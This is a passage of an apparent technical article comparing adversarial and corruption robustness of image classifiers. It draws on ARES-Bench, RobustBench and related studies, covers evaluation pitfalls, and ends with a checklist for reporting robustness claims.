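| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 49.7% |
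| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 54.4% | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training made mCE worse in ten of the eleven pairs, with an average rise of 9.5 points across all eleven. The pairs are not perfectly matched, because Liu and colleagues took most of the ordinary networks from other groups, whose training procedures may differ. The mismatch could explain part of the 22-point loss for Wide-ResNet-50, whose ordinary version was unusually accurate for its family.

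ViT-B, a plain transformer, is the exception. Liu and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples act as extra training data for this design, which needs more data because it has few built-in assumptions about images. The ViT-B trained without adversarial examples was also poorly trained by the standards of the architecture. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached an mCE of 42.5%, about 21 points better than the adversarially trained one.

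The effect of adversarial training also depends on how the images change. All eleven architectures did better on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the photographs have the textures of paintings, and all eleven did worse on ObjectNet, which agrees with the results of Moayeri and colleagues. (The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists style transfer among the changes that adversarially trained networks handle badly.)

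Liu and colleagues also checked whether the shift towards low frequencies occurs in newer architectures. They blurred each image with a low-pass filter and found the narrowest band of low frequencies that still gave the correct label. With adversarial training, the average width on their scale fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B. It fell in all 14 pairs they measured, so adversarially trained transformers also depend more on broad patterns.

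### What architecture and pre-training change

Architecture makes a large difference to robust accuracy. With the same kind of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 34.1% for ResNet-50, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L, the largest Swin transformer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers, such as larger filters and fewer normalisation layers. Because it does almost as well as Swin, Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to these choices rather than to the transformer's way of comparing patches. They did not test the choices one at a time, and the larger networks in each family also did better.

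Among adversarially trained networks, those that resist attacks best also do best on corruptions. Across the twelve networks that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained, robust accuracy and the ImageNet-C score (100% minus mCE) have a correlation of 0.97. Changing the training of a fixed architecture therefore involves a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, but changing the architecture while keeping adversarial training does not.

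Whether such a network counts as robust to both depends on which network it is compared with. The adversarially trained Swin-L has 78.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 56.6%. It does better on every score than an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 75.9% clean accuracy, an mCE of 76.7%, and almost no robust accuracy at 4/255. But although it resists attacks better than a Swin-L with ImageNet-21K pre-training and no adversarial training, its mCE is about 18 points higher than that network's 38.7%.

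Pre-training on more images improves results on corruptions. It lowered the mCE of ViT-L from 64.6% to 34.7% and raised its clean accuracy from 75.2% to 85.8%. Without the larger collection, pre-training ViT-L to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images lowered its mCE to 43.8%.

Pre-training did much less for robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin-B starting from ImageNet-21K weights and got 57.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.3% from random weights, though the pre-trained model converged faster. For ViT-B, starting from CLIP's image encoder lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. The researchers think adversarial training largely overwrote what CLIP had learned.

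Changes to the training procedure helped more. A Swin-S with plain adversarial training had 48.7% robust accuracy and 73.9% clean accuracy. Adding random image edits, mixup, softened labels and averaging of the weights over the course of training raised these to 55.6% and 76.6%. Mixup alone contributed 5.2 points of robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no ImageNet-C scores for the intermediate networks, so the experiment does not show which of these changes also improved accuracy on corrupted images.

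### Models that appear on both RobustBench lists

RobustBench ranks corruption accuracy separately from accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Few models have scores on both kinds of list. In the tables of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues provide, as they stood on 22 May 2026, these were the CIFAR-10 networks with both scores, with the leaders of two lists for comparison:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Under AutoAttack |
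|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption leader (2021) | 96.6% | 92.8% | not listed |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, ℓ2 version (2021) | 95.7% | 88.2% | 82.3% (ℓ2, 0.5) |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, ℓ∞ version (2021) | 92.2% | 82.8% | 66.6% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy* (2022) | 88.7% | 80.1% | 57.8% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training* (2022) | 85.3% | 76.8% | 58.0% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
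| ℓ∞ leader (2024) | 93.7% | not listed | 73.7% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% (both) |

The ℓ2 network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* is the clearest example of a model that does well on both tests. It ranks fourth of 21 under ℓ2 attacks and tenth of 17 on corruptions, and it beats the ordinary network even on clean images. However, it is very large and was trained on additional images, so comparing it with the ordinary network does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

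The tables do not give its score under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which is probably much lower because these perturbations can be more than three times as long as the ℓ2 perturbations it trained on. The ℓ∞ version resists ℓ∞ attacks fairly well. It ranks eleventh of 76 on that list and fourteenth on corruptions, where it still beats the ordinary network by nine points.

No network is near the top of both kinds of list. The nine best on corruptions have no listed robust accuracy, and the ten best under ℓ∞ attacks have no listed corruption score. Most of the corruption leaders use AugMix or similar augmentations, or are compressed networks, and the earlier results for AugMix suggest that their robust accuracy at the standard radii would be close to zero. But a missing score doesn't always mean that a network would do badly. The corruption list has hardly changed since 2022, while the ℓ∞ list includes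 several networks from 2024, so a newer network may do well on both without anyone having entered it in both lists.

Only one ImageNet model, a Wide-ResNet-50 from 2020, has entries for both kinds of robustness. It has 38.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.5% on ImageNet-C for the ordinary ResNet-50. The leading corruption entry, a transformer from 2022, reaches 67.6% on ImageNet-C, and the leading ℓ∞ entry reaches 59.7% under attack. Liu and colleagues report both scores for much better networks, so their results are more informative here.

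### Extra data, synthetic data and mixtures of models

The CIFAR-100 tables allow a fairly well-controlled comparison of training with and without extra data. Two networks from one 2020 paper have the same architecture and the same kind of adversarial training, but one also trained on additional images.

| CIFAR-100 network | Clean | CIFAR-100-C | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training images | 60.9% | 49.5% | 30.0% |
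| With additional images | 69.2% | 56.0% | 36.9% |

All three scores rose by six to nine points. Extra data therefore reduces the conflict between the two kinds of robustness, although the better network still scores 15 points below the top scorer on corruptions.

Many of the recent gains in robust accuracy come from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way reached 64.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks in 2021. In 2023, a network with the same architecture, trained on images from a better diffusion model, reached 70.7%. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 93.3% compared with 88.5%. The tables have no corruption scores for either network, so they do not show whether synthetic images help as much against corruptions.

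Another approach, MixedNUTS (2024), mixes the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one without further training. On ImageNet it has 81.5% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the Swin-L from ARES-Bench. Its higher clean accuracy might carry over to corrupted images, but MixedNUTS also has no listed corruption score.

One can also average the weights instead of the outputs. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, combine networks that are robust to different ℓp attacks:

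θ = λ θ₁ + (1 − λ) θ₂

Changing λ shifts the balance of robustness between the attacks, without joint training on all of them. A few examples are enough to choose the mixture for a new kind of image. The best λ for corrupted images may not be the best for attacks, so a claim of robustness to both requires both scores at the same λ.

### How much clean accuracy explains

Liu and colleagues note that results on ImageNet-C closely follow clean accuracy. Among the 24 networks with only ordinary training, the correlation between clean accuracy and the ImageNet-C score, calculated from their tables, is 0.95, and each additional point of clean accuracy goes with a fall of about 3.1 points in mCE.

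All twelve of the networks that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained have a lower mCE than this relationship predicts from their clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-S, for example, has 76.1% clean accuracy after adversarial training. An ordinary network with that accuracy would have an mCE of about 71%, but ConvNeXt-S has 63.5%. The loss of clean accuracy is therefore more than enough to explain these networks' losses on ImageNet-C. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the ordinary networks with low clean accuracy are mostly older designs, which may handle corruptions badly for other reasons.

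The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10, where the four adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench table keep between 90% and 92% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images and the ordinary network keeps 78%. The four differ in corruption accuracy mainly because they differ in clean accuracy. On ImageNet the advantage almost disappears: the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50 keeps 53% and the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 51%.

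Clean accuracy does not explain robust accuracy in the same way. An ordinary network can have 95% clean accuracy and misclassify every attacked image. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed this contrast by deliberately lowering clean accuracy. They trained transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and forced the information about each image through a bottleneck of m numbers just before the final layer. When m is less than ten, the network has to store the classes in overlapping directions, so a change that favours one class also affects others. They argue that attacks exploit this overlap.

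| Size of bottleneck, m | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | PGD, ℓ∞, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

(Each figure is an average over five training runs.)

Accuracy on corrupted images stayed between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy throughout, and accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attacks is not just a side effect of low capacity, because if it were, both scores would have fallen.

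The table does not fully support that conclusion. Accuracy under attack was so low even with the widest bottleneck that it could not fall much further. It also rose slightly as the bottleneck widened, in the same order as clean accuracy. None of these transformers had adversarial training, so the experiment does not test how a bottleneck affects a robust network. It does confirm that an ordinary network can gain 27 points on corruptions and almost nothing under attack, even at a quarter of the standard radius.

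Among adversarially trained networks, clean and robust accuracy rise together, with a correlation of 0.99 across the twelve in ARES-Bench. Clean accuracy therefore predicts both kinds of robustness well among networks with similar adversarial training, but only corruption accuracy among ordinary networks. A comparison that mixes the two groups can produce almost any correlation, depending on how many of each it includes.

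### Attacks on images that have already changed

A network that scores well on attacks and corruptions separately may not do well when someone attacks a corrupted image. The ℓ2 network from *Fixing Data Augmentation* has 82.3% accuracy under attack and 88.2% on corruptions, so the two sets of failures together cover at most 29.5% of cases. In at least 70.5% of cases, the network both resists the attack on the clean image and labels the corrupted copy correctly. But this gives no lower limit on its accuracy when someone attacks the corrupted copy itself, because a foggy image may lie much closer to a class boundary than the clean one did.

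*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how robust accuracy changes when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images. It tested 706 robust models on 23 naturalistic changes in the images and on six kinds of attack not used in their training. On the changed images, robustness fell by an average of 18% under ℓ∞ attacks and 31% under ℓ2 attacks for CIFAR-10 models, and by 24% under ℓ∞ attacks for ImageNet models. A score on the standard test images therefore overstates how well a model resists attacks in new conditions.

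Robustness on the original images still predicted robustness on the changed ones well. The relationship was close to a straight line for many of the changes, so Li and colleagues could estimate how robust current methods could become on changed images. They predict that these methods are unlikely to reach high robustness there, even if they keep improving on the standard test.

Li and colleagues report that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation can all improve robustness on changed images. Some combinations also greatly improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, with little loss of resistance to the familiar one. Largely the same methods helped in ARES-Bench and on RobustBench, but an important difference is that the attacker in Li and colleagues' tests acts on the changed image.

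### What can distort a corruption score

The JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's files can affect noise scores far more than it affected the fog results. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise. It labelled 57% of images correctly when they added severe noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the released files for the same corruption. Compression probably turns independent noise into small patterns that were absent from the network's training data. A method that makes a network robust to compression could therefore raise its "Gaussian noise" score substantially without making it any more robust to noise.

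How the images are prepared also affects the results. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues found that their ImageNet test had been enlarging the ImageNet-C images to 256 × 256 pixels and then cropping them to 224 × 224, although the files were already that size. Removing this step swapped the top two models on the list.

Training augmentations may resemble the test corruptions, even when they have different names. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured the similarity between image changes by their effect on a network's features. Augmentations tended to help more on the corruptions they were closer to. When the researchers tested recent augmentation methods on new corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C, the networks did considerably worse. A good score on ImageNet-C can therefore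 reflect a fortunate choice of augmentations more than a general ability to handle degraded images.

For similar reasons, RobustBench added a second set of ImageNet corruptions, 3D Common Corruptions. This set uses the geometry of a scene to make twelve changes that are more realistic, such as fog that thickens with distance and blur from a camera focused on the wrong object. Croce and colleagues explain that existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C, but they still rank models by ImageNet-C score.

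Researchers can also overfit by using the test corruptions to choose settings. If they try twenty training radii and report the best result, the score will be somewhat inflated, even if they never train on a test image. Tuning on the benchmark's four extra corruptions avoids this.

A good average can hide a failure on one corruption. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with the strongest fog:

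| Network | Strongest fog | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, ResNet-50 | 38.8% | 49.3% |
| Adversarially trained, with early stopping | 22.0% | 53.4% |
| Adversarially trained, with unlabelled images | 31.1% | 59.5% |

They add that adversarial training still helps on average over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

### What can distort a robustness score

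A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In ARES-Bench, the adversarially trained transformer XCiT-L had 55.7% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 57.1% under PGD with 100 steps. PGD should do at least as much damage as the one-step attack, so either it ran badly on this network or the published figure contains an error. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 49.6%, so relying on PGD would have overstated the network's robustness by 7.5 points.

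Small samples add uncertainty. An accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points. Liu and colleagues report 62.3% under AutoAttack for their Swin-L, while RobustBench lists 59.6% for the published model. For their ConvNeXt-L, they report 60.1% and RobustBench lists 58.5%. Gaps of this size between two models tested on 1,000 images are therefore weak evidence that one is better, although testing both on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

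A small attack radius can make a result look better than it is. On ImageNet, for example, Adversarial Noise Training and AdA improved robustness to attacks at small fractions of the usual radii. Both papers state the radius clearly, but a summary such as "more robust to attacks" omits it.

Ranks and ratios can mislead too. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) compared four small networks on seven sets of medical images, training on only 50 images per class. Their preferred network, ZACH-ViT, had the best average rank on clean and on corrupted images, and the second-best under ten-step PGD. Yet under PGD it kept only 18% of its clean performance, averaged over radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Ranking high among four fragile networks does not make a network robust, and Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero do not claim that it does.

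The ratio of corrupted to clean performance can favour a network with low clean accuracy. In the same comparison, ABMIL, another of the four networks, kept 96% of its clean performance on corrupted images, while ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ABMIL had a lower clean score than ZACH-ViT on most of the datasets, and its average rank on the corrupted images was much worse.

### What a claim of robustness to both should report

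These sources of error suggest a minimum set of results, all of which should come from the same set of weights, with the same image preprocessing and the same defences switched on.

- **Clean accuracy**, for the model and for an ordinary network with the same architecture, training data and augmentations. Without this second network, nobody can tell whether a gain comes from the defence or from better training.
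- **Corruption accuracy** for each of the 15 corruptions, as well as the average, and mCE on ImageNet. If the training images included noise or anything else that resembles a test corruption, the paper should also give the average without the affected corruptions.
- **A second set of corruptions** that played no part in designing the method or choosing its settings.
- **Robust accuracy under AutoAttack** at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, or 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, with the number of images. A curve over smaller and larger radii shows whether the result depends on the one used in training.
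- **An adaptive attack** if the defence uses randomness, purifies its input or changes the network at test time. Croce and colleagues also invite such attacks on ordinary defences when AutoAttack's own results suggest that it has overestimated robustness.
- **Robust accuracy on corrupted images**, at least for one noise, one blur, fog and low contrast. This is the only item on the list that tests both kinds of change at once, and a border gate with a dirty lens and a dishonest traveller needs exactly that number.

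Training each network several times with different random seeds would show how much of a small gain is due to chance. This may take too much compute for very large networks, but in that case researchers should not rank methods by a difference of half a point.
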